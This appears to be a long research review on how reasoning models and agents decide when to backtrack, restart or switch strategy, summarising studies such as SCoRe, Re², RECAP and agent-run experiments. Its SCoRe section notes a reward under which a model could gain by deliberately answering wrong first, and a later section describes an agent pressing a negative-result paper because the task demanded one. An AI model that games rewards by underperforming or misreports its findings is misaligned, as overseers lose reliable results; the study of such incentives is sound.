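A model that writes "let me start over" adds four words to its context and removes nothing. On a true fresh start, it chooses the next token according to

P(next token | question)

After the announcement, it chooses according to

P(next token | question, failed attempt, "let me start over")

Restarting after a failed attempt is the same as starting fresh only if the model has learned to ignore everything in that attempt, and the way it generates text doesn't force it to. The old notation, a misread condition or a wrong intermediate result can all influence what comes next. A restart may also change very little. In R1-Zero's "aha moment", the model went back to the beginning and took the same first step again.

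Keeping the old text also has advantages. The model can reuse a correct lemma, and it has a record of what it has already tried. A harness that deletes a failed branch removes this information along with the bad influence, and the model may repeat the same mistake.

### One long trace or several independent attempts

Independent attempts keep earlier failed work out of the context. They can also take less computation per token, because a standard language model relates each token to all the earlier ones, and this part of the computation grows with the square of the length. Ten traces of 1,000 tokens involve about 10 × 1,000², or 10 million, such relations, while one trace of 10,000 tokens involves about 100 million.

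Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, compared backtracking with making many separate attempts, using equal computation for each. They tested both on Sudoku and Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For each game, they trained one small model on traces of a depth-first search, which follows one line of play until it fails and then returns to the last choice. This model wrote one long trace with backtracking. They trained another small model only on correct solutions, had it make many separate attempts, and kept the best.

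The separate attempts outperformed the long trace on Countdown at every budget, but the long trace did better on Sudoku. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference to Sudoku's deeper search, in which each step builds on earlier ones.

An example shows why depth matters. Suppose a puzzle requires 20 correct choices in a row and the model makes each one correctly 80% of the time. A complete attempt succeeds with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, so the model needs about 87 attempts on average. If it could notice and undo each wrong choice immediately, it would need only about 25 choices in total. With three choices instead of 20, a complete attempt succeeds about half the time and two attempts are usually enough.

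How much backtracking helps in this example depends on how early the model notices its mistakes. In Sudoku, a wrong digit often leads to a visible conflict in the grid. But in Countdown, a poor first operation may look reasonable until the final result misses the target, and by then the model has little to gain from having kept the earlier steps.

Training on search traces also caused problems for the Countdown model. It learned to try possibilities in a fixed order, and it made more mistakes before finding a solution than the model that had seen only correct solutions. It also used tokens on steps it could have worked out without writing them down. Qin and colleagues improved it by mixing search orders in the training data and leaving out some steps, but separate attempts still did better at larger budgets.

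Reinforcement learning changed the comparison. After this training, the backtracking model solved nearly 70% of the Countdown puzzles at the largest budget, while the search traces it had originally learned from solved 57%. It had found search strategies that weren't in its training data. The other model's single-attempt accuracy rose to 42%, but its attempts became more alike, and extra attempts helped it less. In the extreme case, a model that always solved the same 42% of puzzles and failed the rest would gain nothing from more attempts.

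The Countdown models had only 17 million parameters and were trained only on the game, so the exact results may not carry over to general language models, though the reasons behind them probably do. Separate attempts work best when they are short, differ from one another, and leave little work worth keeping when they fail. If the model can detect a mistake soon after making it and most of its earlier work remains useful, a long trace works best.

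Making separate attempts also requires a reliable way to choose among the answers. A simple program can check a Countdown or Sudoku solution, but few open-ended problems can be checked this way. Huang and Yang's models, for example, were poor at picking the best of their own olympiad solutions.

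## Training, prompts and outside help

Reasoning models learn when to change strategy mostly from a reward that depends only on the final answer. Suppose that for the earlier algebra problem, in which two numbers add up to 10 and multiply to 20, a model in training writes these two traces.

| First trace | Second trace |
|---|---|
| Writes down the identity for the sum of cubes | Writes down the identity for the sum of cubes |
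| Calculates 1000 − 600 | Writes "alternatively" and drops the identity |
| Answers 400 | Finds 5 + √5 and 5 − √5, cubes both and adds the cubes |
| | Answers 400 |

Both traces receive a reward of 1, even though the switch in the second was unnecessary. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, including these two, DeepSeek's formula gives each correct attempt a score of about +1.73. Training applies that score to every token, so the word "alternatively" becomes more likely along with the steps that produced the answer. *InT* (2026) defines credit assignment as the problem of working out how much each step contributed to the result.

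The reward contains some indirect information about switching. Suppose that at a certain point, continuing succeeds 40% of the time and switching 70%, and the model does each half the time. Switches appear in 64% of the correct traces but only 33% of the wrong ones, so training gradually makes switching at that point more likely. This takes many attempts that pass through similar points, and a group of 16 may include few. When both choices always lead to the right answer, both earn the same reward. If all 16 attempts fail, they all score zero, so the model learns nothing from a problem that may have needed a different strategy.

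Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Credit Where It's Due*, measured how much unused work remains after this kind of training. They had language models mark which earlier steps each step in a trace relies on, and counted a step as a dead end if the answer didn't depend on it. Depending on which model did the marking, dead ends made up 24% to 29% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's steps before training and 20% to 25% afterwards.

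The training method RECAP gives more credit to steps that the answer depends on, especially if they also make the right answer more probable. It reduced dead ends to between 5% and 6% of steps. Compared with ordinary training, it raised accuracy by 2.0 to 3.7 points on four mathematics tests and shortened traces by 8% to 31%.

However, RECAP wouldn't correct the second algebra trace, because this kind of credit measures only whether the model used a step, not whether it should have stayed with it. The answer there depends on the cubes, so the detour would get most of the credit and the abandoned identity would get none, even though the identity was the better plan.

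### Learning from mistakes and repairs

Another approach is to show the model examples of people or models changing course. Tian Ye (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on synthetic mathematics solutions in which a correction immediately followed each wrong step. These models reasoned more accurately than models trained on the same amount of error-free text. This fits Tsui's later finding that training on traces with corrections shrinks the self-correction blind spot. But corrections that immediately follow an error teach a model to fix individual steps rather than to recognise that its plan is failing.

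Examples also tend to leave out the reason for a choice. *Reasoning modes*, a research summary, describes an experiment with chains of variables in which the model could compute several variables next, but only one led towards the target. Training on correct solutions made the model more confident in these choices, but it was just as confident when it chose the wrong variable. The solutions didn't include any explanation of how to choose. A trace in which someone switches from coordinates to geometry could have the same effect if the writer doesn't explain what was wrong with the coordinates.

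Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, found that imitation was also a poor way to teach revision. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer competition mathematics problems, told it that its solution might contain an error, and had it answer again. After they trained it on pairs of wrong and corrected answers, it was better at correcting mistakes the original model had made but worse at correcting the ones it now made itself.

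Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second attempt didn't work either. A model can get the second answer right by correcting a wrong first answer, or by getting the first right and repeating it. Both earn the same reward on the training problems, and the model learned to repeat its first answer.

Their method, SCoRe, prevents this in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second attempt and penalises the model if its first attempts drift away from those it wrote before training. Since the first attempts stay about as flawed as before, the model can earn more only by improving on them. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

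bonus = α × (reward for second attempt − reward for first attempt)

| First attempt | Second attempt | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 + α |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 − α |

Kumar and colleagues recommend setting α above 1. As written, the objective then gives more reward for a wrong answer followed by a right one than for two right answers, so a model could increase its reward by deliberately getting the first answer wrong. The results show no sign of this, since 60.0% of first answers were right with and without the bonus.

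The next table gives the results on 500 mathematics problems. The last two columns are percentages of all problems.

| Training | First answer right (%) | Second answer right (%) | Wrong to right (%) | Right to wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Imitation of wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Review lowered the untrained model's score by 11.2 points and raised the trained model's by 4.4. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers, so the model had mainly learned to leave right answers alone. In coding, where Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro, most of the improvement came from correcting wrong answers. How much each part of the method contributes is less certain. Without the first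 stage, the gain from review fell from 4.4 to 2.2 points, but that is a difference of only 11 problems.

SCoRe was one of the first methods to make unaided revision clearly worthwhile, but the model still revises only when prompted to. Reasoning models now revise within one long trace and have to determine when to do so without being prompted.

### The habits a model starts with

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does some of the time. Gandhi and colleagues showed the effect of this limit by giving two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same training on Countdown, an arithmetic game. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. The models' traces showed that even before training, Qwen checked results, backtracked, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did.

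To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on example traces that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display them. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Examples with empty reasoning, or with filler of the same length, left it at 30% to 35%, so extra tokens alone didn't help. Examples that displayed the habits but ended in wrong answers worked as well as correct ones.

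That last result makes sense because the later training checks the answers, so the examples only have to make the model try things that the reward can strengthen or weaken. When the examples displayed all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and checking and weakened the other two. The traces with wrong answers still showed a sensible way to search for Countdown solutions, so the result doesn't mean that faulty reasoning is generally good training material. Countdown also rewards backtracking more directly than most problems do.

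In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), base models did so little meaningful backtracking that the researchers also had to teach it with examples before starting reinforcement learning. The examples that worked best returned to an earlier point with a high estimated chance of success and finished the solution from there. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) varied the number of backtracks in the examples. One backtrack worked best for Countdown, harder puzzles needed more, and backtracking generally lowered performance on the easiest task.

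The same limit applies to whole strategies. *Select and Improve* (2026) used problems that required either working forward step by step or undoing operations from a known result. Models that had learned only one strategy levelled off at about 60% or 50% on longer problems. A model that had seen both quickly learned during reinforcement learning to use the right one for each problem. But it chose the strategy at the start, which doesn't require detecting that a strategy already in use is failing.

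### Rewarding the decision to start again

Some methods from 2026 reward the decision itself. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) returns to a point within a trace and samples several new continuations. These continuations share everything up to that point, so differences in their results reflect what the model did next. Resetting to the step the model identifies as its first error outperformed both ordinary training and resetting to random points, but it depends on the model's ability to find its own errors.

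SteadyThought trains models only to continue. By contrast, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Re²*, train a model to choose between continuing and starting again. The software takes eight attempts at a problem, cuts each at a random point in its first 80%, and samples eight continuations from each cut. A continuation earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model asks to start again, it earns the estimated chance that a new attempt will succeed:

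reward for restarting = c × (1 − sᴿ) / (1 − s)

Here c is the share of continuations from the other seven cuts that reach the right answer, s is the share that ask to restart, and R is the maximum number of rounds, which was five. If c is 0.4 and s is 0.2, restarting has an expected reward of 0.50, so the model does best to restart whenever continuing has less than a 50% chance of success. This is the earlier formula's comparison between continuing and switching, except that restarting has no token penalty. The model also starts afresh, because the software discards the failed attempt.

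Restarts rose from 0.5% of responses to over 30%. They became common within the first 20 training steps and then gradually rarer, which suggests that the model first learned to restart and then learned to do so more selectively. For five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, average accuracy across five tests was 2.7 to 5.8 points higher than with DAPO, a standard method that rewards only final answers.

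Those gains partly reflect extra attempts, because the Re² models could restart until they gave an answer, while the others answered once. If a model restarts 30% of the time, each answer takes about 1.4 attempts on average, and hard problems take more. When Wang, Xu and colleagues gave both methods the same number of attempts and took a majority vote, Re² was consistently ahead only above 64 attempts. With few attempts, Re² could do worse because many ended without an answer.

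### Choosing a strategy before answering

Other work from 2026 treats the choice of strategy as a separate event, which makes it easier to analyse. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, assume that a model first picks a strategy and then produces an answer with it:

P(strategy, answer | question) = P(strategy | question) × P(answer | question, strategy)

Separating the choice of a strategy from the ability to carry it out made it possible to show mathematically how training on one subject can harm performance on another. If the training problems favour a strategy, the model becomes more likely to choose it on similar-looking problems, including ones where it can't work. The model may then fail even though it can still carry out the strategy it needs.

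In one comparison, Qwen3-14B used fewer different strategies after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Over 16 responses to each of 240 questions, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding question, the original model used three strategies, while the trained model used the same one all 16 times. After such training, a model that restarts is more likely to return to the same plan.

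In 12.7% of its responses, the trained model used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 responses to that question. The original model may already have used some of these strategies occasionally, since a strategy it used in 5% of responses would have a 44% chance of not appearing in a sample of 16.

In *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) try to extract the choice of strategy from a trained model. They add a variable that the model sets before it responds, and train it to explain the tokens that were hardest to predict, since these often mark the points where strategies diverge. On controlled tasks such as sorting and finding paths through a grid, the variable came to correspond to known strategies.

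Neither model allows for a change of strategy midway. Cheng and colleagues label a response by the strategy that produced its final conclusion. If a model used 5,000 tokens working with coordinates and then solved the problem with a short geometric argument, they would count only the geometric argument. Their results therefore concern which strategy a model ends up using and provide little evidence about when it should drop one.

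*Know Thy Reasoner* adds a simple form of switching. Each attempt uses one approach, and after a failure the model either keeps the same approach or switches to another. Suppose approach A works 60% of the time, approach B works 10% of the time, and the model can make two attempts.

| How often the model starts with A | Solved if it keeps its approach after a failure | Solved if it switches after a failure |
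|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51.5% | 64.0% |
| 90% | 77.5% | 64.0% |

If the model chooses at random, a failed attempt probably used B, the worse strategy, so it should switch. If it usually starts with A, a failure was probably bad luck with the better strategy, and switching does harm. The better a model gets at choosing its first strategy, the more evidence it should need before abandoning it. The calculation also assumes that the model knows when an attempt has failed, which is often the hard part.

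Training can also use strategies that a model rarely chooses. Ordinary training stalls on problems where every attempt gets the same result. On these problems, the method in *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) steers the model towards other strategies it can already carry out. Compared with ordinary training, this raised accuracy by 0.9 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 1.7 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

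### Forcing a model to think longer

Developers can also make a model reconsider without training it. Muennighoff and colleagues popularised a technique called budget forcing in *s1* (2025). As *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it, the software can cut the reasoning off at a limit or add "Wait" when the model is about to finish, so that it keeps going.

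Prompting a model to think longer can help in moderation. In one test in *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as repeated prompts to wait and think more increased the average reasoning from 385 to 1,100 tokens. Accuracy fell to 70.3% when the prompts increased the average to 15,980 tokens.

The repair and damage rates from the experiments on finished answers help explain this. If each "Wait" repairs a share r of the wrong answers and damages a share b of the right ones, accuracy moves towards

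r / (r + b)

If each round repairs 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones, accuracy settles at 80%, wherever the model starts. But fixed rates can't make accuracy rise and then fall, so the rates must have changed along the way. Perhaps the model fixed the easy mistakes in the first rounds, then found little to repair in later ones but could still spoil right answers.

Models that already check their work gain less from being forced to continue reasoning. In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), forcing small models distilled from R1 to continue lengthened their reasoning from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens, while accuracy steadily fell. According to the paper, the "Wait" added to force each continuation makes such models second-guess themselves and try other branches instead of building on useful partial work.

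*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found a similar decline when nothing forced the model to think longer. Accuracy in a 32-billion-parameter R1 model fell from 54.2% at 6,000–8,000 tokens to 47.3% at 12,000–16,000, almost exactly as it did when the software imposed the length. On a separate set of mathematics problems, the best length ranged from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level to 7,500 for the hardest, so any fixed amount of extra thinking will be wrong for many problems.

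The word "Wait" contains no information about whether the current plan is working. The prompt instructing tool-using agents to switch strategies after a failure was more useful for two of the four models tested, because it tied the switch to an observable event.

### Who changes course in long work

On a task that takes hours, a model doesn't have to decide alone when to change strategy. The harness can prompt it for a new plan or start another attempt, and a person can step in. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), Lim, Huang and colleagues studied agents that had ten hours to improve a small language model by training it. They counted a change of strategy only if the agent changed the training algorithm, the data source or the sequence of training stages, so adjusting a learning rate didn't count.

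Across 1,338 recorded attempts, the agents changed strategy from one training run to the next only 74 times out of 3,557, or 2.1%. Their starting strategies depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually began by training all of the model's parameters, and Codex CLI by training a small added set. Switching rarely isn't necessarily a mistake, since the agents averaged fewer than four training runs per attempt and their first strategy may often have been good enough. But they rarely switched even on competition mathematics, where their final scores were close to zero.

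Lim and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.6 a journal of its experiments, a library of training advice and a second agent that evaluated its progress. Claude adopted all 22 of the evaluator's suggestions for improving its current strategy and none of the 21 suggestions for changing strategy. In one case, Claude wrote a program for reinforcement learning, as the evaluator had suggested, but never ran it.

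A direct instruction worked better. The researchers copied three runs partway through and told the agent to switch to a specific alternative. With the same remaining time, the redirected copies beat the original runs on all three tests, by up to 17.44 points. When they asked the agent to reconsider without naming an alternative, it kept its strategy every time.

The comparison favours the human instruction, because the researchers chose when to intervene and which alternative to suggest after seeing a completed run. They also tested only one run per task. Lim and colleagues tried newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, but left them out because the models' results varied widely or the models had been trained on the test questions, so their ability to change strategy remains unclear.

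The timing of human help also mattered. In another experiment, a human reviewer approved the plan before training began and switched the agent from imitation learning to reinforcement learning. The agent then stuck to the new plan as firmly as it had stuck to its own. Lim and colleagues suspect that, as the work goes on, recent logs and error messages distract the agent from the question of whether to change strategy.

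*TrainExplorer* (2026) is a harness that plans the training strategy separately from carrying it out. It changed the training objective or the data between consecutive runs 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. These rates alone don't show whether each change was worth making.

Accounts of mathematical discoveries in 2026 describe different ways of dividing the work. In *Claude's Cycles*, Knuth (2026) describes how Claude solved part of a problem from his research on directed graphs, which are networks of one-way links. The task was to divide the links of a graph with m³ points into three closed routes, each visiting every point once. Knuth writes that his friend Filip Stappers, who had found solutions for every m from 4 to 16, had the idea of giving the question to Claude.

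Claude Opus 4.6 found a construction for all odd m above 1 after 31 explorations, according to the interactive guide *Claude's Cycles*. *Notes on Knuth's Hamiltonian Cycles Paper* (2026) recounts that Stappers gave Claude a structured workflow, repeatedly reminded it to record its progress, and restarted sessions after errors. The restarts kept the search going, but Stappers restarted because of errors, not because a strategy seemed to have failed. For even m, Claude solved the cases 4, 6 and 8 but couldn't generalise them, and it eventually stopped writing correct programs, so a person watching could see that the work had stalled, whether or not Claude could.

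Levent Alpöge helped make the strategic decision in the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis to redirect the search towards a different mathematical setting, according to MoveTheNeedle.news's summary of his account.

A model seems to have needed no such guidance on the unit distance problem. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and mathematicians long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. In May 2026, OpenAI announced in *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* that a general-purpose reasoning model had found an infinite family of better arrangements. Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues published a shorter, human-verified version of the argument in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*.

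The model produced the proof "in one shot", and people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the presentation, according to Natural20's *OpenAI's internal model discovers new math*. This account describes the successful run and doesn't rule out others that failed. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine mathematicians, told Scientific American that AI systems can try all the known methods and persist longer in difficult territory without getting overwhelmed. Such persistence could mean staying with one unpromising idea until it works, or dropping many ideas. The outside experts saw only an edited version of the model's chain of thought, so they couldn't reliably tell how often it had changed course.

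## Why the timing of a switch is harder to score than an answer

Graders score a final answer by comparing it with an answer key. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that most benchmarks grade only the final answer because this is simple and objective and makes results comparable across models. There is no such key for a switch. Switching was a good decision if it gave the model a better chance of success than continuing would have, but a trace shows only what happened after the choice the model made.

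The better choice also depends on the model and its remaining budget. For example, two models might have the same half-finished coordinate solution to a geometry problem that could be solved with a shorter argument using similar triangles.

| Model | Tokens left | Chance of success if it continues | Chance of success if it switches | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 80% | 30% | Continue |
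| A | 3,000 | 10% | 30% | Switch |
| B | 8,000 | 35% | 60% | Switch |

Model A is good at algebra but usually needs about 6,000 more tokens to finish it. Model B makes more algebra mistakes and is better at geometry. An answer key that gave both models the same mark for switching from algebra to geometry would be wrong about one of them. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) describes the same problem with agents that repair computer networks. If researchers score an action by how often the agent succeeds afterwards, the score depends on whether that agent can recover from the state it is in.

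The final answer is weak evidence of whether any single decision was good. For example, model A might switch by mistake with 8,000 tokens left and still get the right answer 30% of the time, while model B might make a good switch and still get the wrong answer 40% of the time. In a test with equal numbers of these two switches, a third of the right answers would follow a bad switch, and 36% of the wrong answers would follow a good one.

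Reading the trace doesn't always show whether a switch was well timed either. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 traces that reached the right answer despite an error in the reasoning. In eight of them, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model repaired it before concluding. The error undermined the argument for the answer in only two. In a pilot, graders disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, which is where most changes of strategy would occur.

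### Estimating the choice the model didn't make

Researchers can return to the point of a switch and sample rollouts, which are continuations to a final answer. In some rollouts the model keeps its strategy, and in others it switches. Suppose 9 of the 20 rollouts that keep the strategy reach the right answer, compared with 5 of the 20 that switch. Keeping the strategy then appears to be better by 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20.

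*The Critical Horizon* (2026) gives the variance of a success rate V, estimated from W independent rollouts, as V(1 − V)/W. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how far chance typically moves it, is therefore

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 20 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 20) ≈ 0.15

The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.09 to 0.49, so the experiment doesn't show which choice was better. With 200 rollouts of each kind, the standard error would fall to about 0.05, which is small enough to distinguish a difference of 0.20 from zero. But testing a trace with 25 switch points would then take 10,000 rollouts, or 40 million tokens at 4,000 tokens per rollout.

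Running 20 rollouts per choice at all 25 points and looking for the worst switch would be misleading, because the largest of the 25 measured differences would be about 0.3 on average even if none of the switches mattered.

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) shows how much computation such estimates require. The study measured how much each sentence in a trace affected the final answer, using R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 100 rollouts per sentence. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so each needed about 14,400 rollouts on average. The study covered 20 traces from ten problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. If a typical rollout was half as long as a full trace, the study generated about 600 million tokens. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), which replaced individual steps and let the model continue from there, also used only ten questions.

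Interrupting the model and making it answer at once takes less compute than running full rollouts. Bogdan and colleagues tried both. Calculations seemed to matter most when the model had to answer immediately, but planning and backtracking had more influence than calculation in full rollouts. A good plan may not improve an immediate answer at all, because the model hasn't carried it out yet, so forced answers would undervalue many good switches.

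Long traces make the problem worse. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) calculates that following a trace of K tokens, with N rollouts at the start and after every s tokens, takes about

N × (K/s + 1)

rollouts. For a trace of 40,000 tokens, with 200 rollouts every 500 tokens, that is 16,200. Doubling the length of the trace roughly doubles both the number of rollouts and their average length, so the cost in tokens goes up about fourfold. Early decisions are the most expensive to evaluate because most of the work is still to come. In the network-repair study, a GPU could complete 618 rollouts an hour from late in a run but only about 18 from the first three turns.

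Hard problems also need more rollouts. *The Variance of Thought* (2026) shows that the number required can grow exponentially with the number of critical choices left. A model that has ten such choices left and makes each one correctly 70% of the time succeeds in about 3% of rollouts. Suppose switching would double that to 6%. Even 200 rollouts with the switch and 200 without it would produce only about 12 and 6 successes, too few to tell reliably whether switching helps.

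It's also unclear what "continuing" should mean in these rollouts. If the model can still switch 100 tokens later, the estimate includes the value of waiting, as in the earlier formula. If the software forbids later switches, the estimate is too low whenever one would have helped. Many rollouts may also be unusable. If the model switches at this point 80% of the time, researchers need about 1,000 ordinary rollouts to get 200 in which it continues.

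Estimating a model's average timing takes much less compute than judging each switch. Researchers could take one switch point from each of 1,000 traces and run two rollouts from it, one that switches and one that continues. With the same success rates as before, these 2,000 rollouts would give a standard error of about 0.02. But an average difference of zero could mean either that the switches made no difference or that good and bad ones cancelled out. Researchers would learn more by also running the comparison at points where the model considered switching but continued. If the model's timing is good, switching should succeed more often than continuing at the points where it switched, and less often at the points where it didn't.

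On some puzzles, software can replace the rollouts. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B on logic grids, planning problems and the 24 Game, in which the player combines numbers to make 24. A second language model translated each step of a trace into a formal operation, and a program then checked whether the branch Qwen3-8B was leaving could still lead to a correct solution. In about half of the cases where words like "alternatively" suggested underthinking, the branch could no longer lead to one, so leaving it was justified.

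This is better evidence than a count of switch words, but it still doesn't measure the value of a switch. The program treats a branch as viable if it can lead to any correct solution, even if Qwen had almost no chance of finding one with its remaining tokens. In the geometry example, the coordinate method still leads to a solution when model A has 3,000 tokens left, yet model A should switch. Human annotators confirmed only 32% of the steps the program flagged as underthinking, even though they could see the program's record of the branch.

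### Separating the switch from its circumstances

Because rollouts take so much compute, many studies compare traces that already exist. But traces with and without switches usually differ in other ways too, most obviously in the difficulty of the problem. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) counted switch words per 1,000 tokens at four levels of difficulty.

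| Model | Easiest level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.16 | 1.81 |
| GLM 5.1 | 1.04 | 3.00 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1.45 | 3.41 |

Comparing success rates within a model or across models doesn't show the effect of switching. Switching looks harmful within a single model because each model switches more on harder problems, where it is also more likely to fail. It looks helpful across the models because Kimi switches most overall and also solves the most problems.

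Length can be similarly misleading. If a model switches once every 1,000 tokens regardless of how well it is doing, a wrong trace of 12,000 tokens contains three times as many switches as a correct one of 4,000. Counting switches per 1,000 tokens removes this effect, but not the effect of difficulty. The mix of tasks also matters. In d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's pooled results, most of the traces with a shift came from a puzzle that the model almost never solved.

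*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a model which reasons in its internal states, without writing text, was 34% more accurate on questions where it changed its preferred answer than on questions where it didn't. The paper concludes that revising makes the model more accurate. But the two groups contain different questions, and the model may have changed its answer more often on questions it could answer correctly.

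The paper's other figures support its conclusion better. In 72% of these cases, the answer the model abandoned was the wrong option most similar to the question, so at most 28% of the abandoned answers were right. After the model changed its answer, it was right in 52% of them. This comparison works because the model already had an answer it could have kept, whereas a half-finished strategy has not yet produced an answer to compare.

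Sampling several traces for each problem controls for difficulty and the mix of tasks, though a bad start can still cause both a switch and a wrong answer. Matched pairs of problems, such as the riddles and their altered versions, show which features of a problem lead a model to an unsuitable strategy, but not when the model would abandon it.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, instead compared histories of about the same length. Their agents answered questions about fictional people and organisations by searching a small set of documents, in which one line of enquiry led to the answer and another was a dead end. Before an agent began, the researchers inserted into its history ten search steps that either followed the dead end or looked at irrelevant documents.

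Qwen3-Next reached the productive line of reasoning in every run with no inserted history, in 87% of runs with the irrelevant history, and in 23.5% with the dead-end history. The longer context therefore accounts for 13 points of the drop, and the dead-end work for the other 63.5. Dead-end work lowered the rate by 15 points for Claude Opus 5 and 5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, and made no difference for MiniMax M2.5.

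This design shows that failed work itself can discourage a switch. Researchers know that switching is right because they built the dead end, but they seldom know this outside an artificial task. Some models also can't be tested this way. Xiao and Yu left out Claude Fable 5 because its safety filter blocks invented tool histories.

Another option is to copy a run midway and change something in only some of the copies. The unchanged copies show how much results vary by chance, as in Ye's test with failing tools. *The Replay Gap* (2026) did this with coding agents, replacing the model in some branches and keeping it in 359 control branches. The outcome changed in five of the branches with a new model and in none of the controls. A recorded run could not have revealed those five changes. However, the agents originally solved only 0% to 3% of the tasks, so few outcomes could change from success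 to failure, and a failure was unlikely to become a success by chance.

Copying a run can also show how a failed attempt affects later work. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents about halfway through long engineering tasks. One copy of each run kept its history, while the other received the same partial solution with the notes, comments and earlier conversation removed. For six of seven models, the next version of the solution scored higher on average with the history, by 0.04 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents with the history sometimes stuck with a poor solution, but it usually helped them avoid approaches already known to fail. The study compared only the next version, so the copy without the history might have caught up later.

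A control branch requires an environment that software can copy exactly, which is easy for a text puzzle and hard for a live website. It also measures only the effect of the change the researchers made, such as telling the agent to switch. An agent that chose when to switch and what to try instead might do better or worse.

Forced continuation, which Peng and colleagues use to find training examples, tests staying with an approach but not leaving it, so it can't show that leaving was a mistake. How good a decision looks also may not predict its effect. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removed single documents from an agent's search results and replayed the search from that point. How useful a document looked on its own didn't predict how much removing it mattered.

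### When there is no answer key

All these methods need some way to tell whether a rollout succeeded. In research and design, people may disagree about that or find out only much later. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees independently review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a new committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

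In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to get more careful judgments. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with $3,000 each in model credits and six days to work. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agents' results as conference reviewers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

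In one run, the agent had to design a method for detecting when new data differ from what a model was built for. It rejected six approaches within 14 hours and, with more than 100 hours left, committed to a paper arguing that no such method would work. AI reviewers then criticised draft after draft, but the agent only added caveats and further checks. A repeat of this task with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same problems.

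The agent may have made both timing errors. It based its early rejections on small experiments, so it could have dropped a good approach too soon, and it then kept a poor one for days. The graders could tell that the paper was bad, but not which decision had ruined it. They also knew an approach that had worked for them, but the agent might not have been able to carry it out. The agent couldn't give up, so it may have reported a negative result because the task required a paper. The researchers themselves disagreed about whether the main cause of the failure was a lack of creativity or the agent sticking to its first conclusions.

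Settling this with 400 rollouts from one early decision, at up to $3,000 each, could cost $1.2 million, and experts would then have to grade 400 papers.

*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) scores a proposed solution to a research-level mathematics problem by how well models do on later work when they use it. Eight rollouts gave a result within 0.05, on average, of the result from 64. This method could help identify a good finished solution, but an unfinished strategy may be promising long before it is useful in later work.

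Researchers can also compare a model's decisions with those of a reference method. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five models choose batches of experiments, then compared their choices with those of statistical methods that estimate both the value and the uncertainty of each option. The models mostly chose options close to ones they had already tested, a habit that wasn't visible in their overall scores. The researchers use the statistical methods to diagnose behaviour and don't claim that they are optimal, so a model that departs from them isn't necessarily making a mistake.

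### What a better test would report

A useful test would count missed switches, where the model continued when switching gave it a better chance, and needless switches, where it left the better strategy. It should also weight each error by how much it lowers the model's chance of success. In the geometry example, a needless switch by model A with 8,000 tokens left lowers that chance by 50 points. Another needless switch might lower it by only two, but a simple count would treat them equally.

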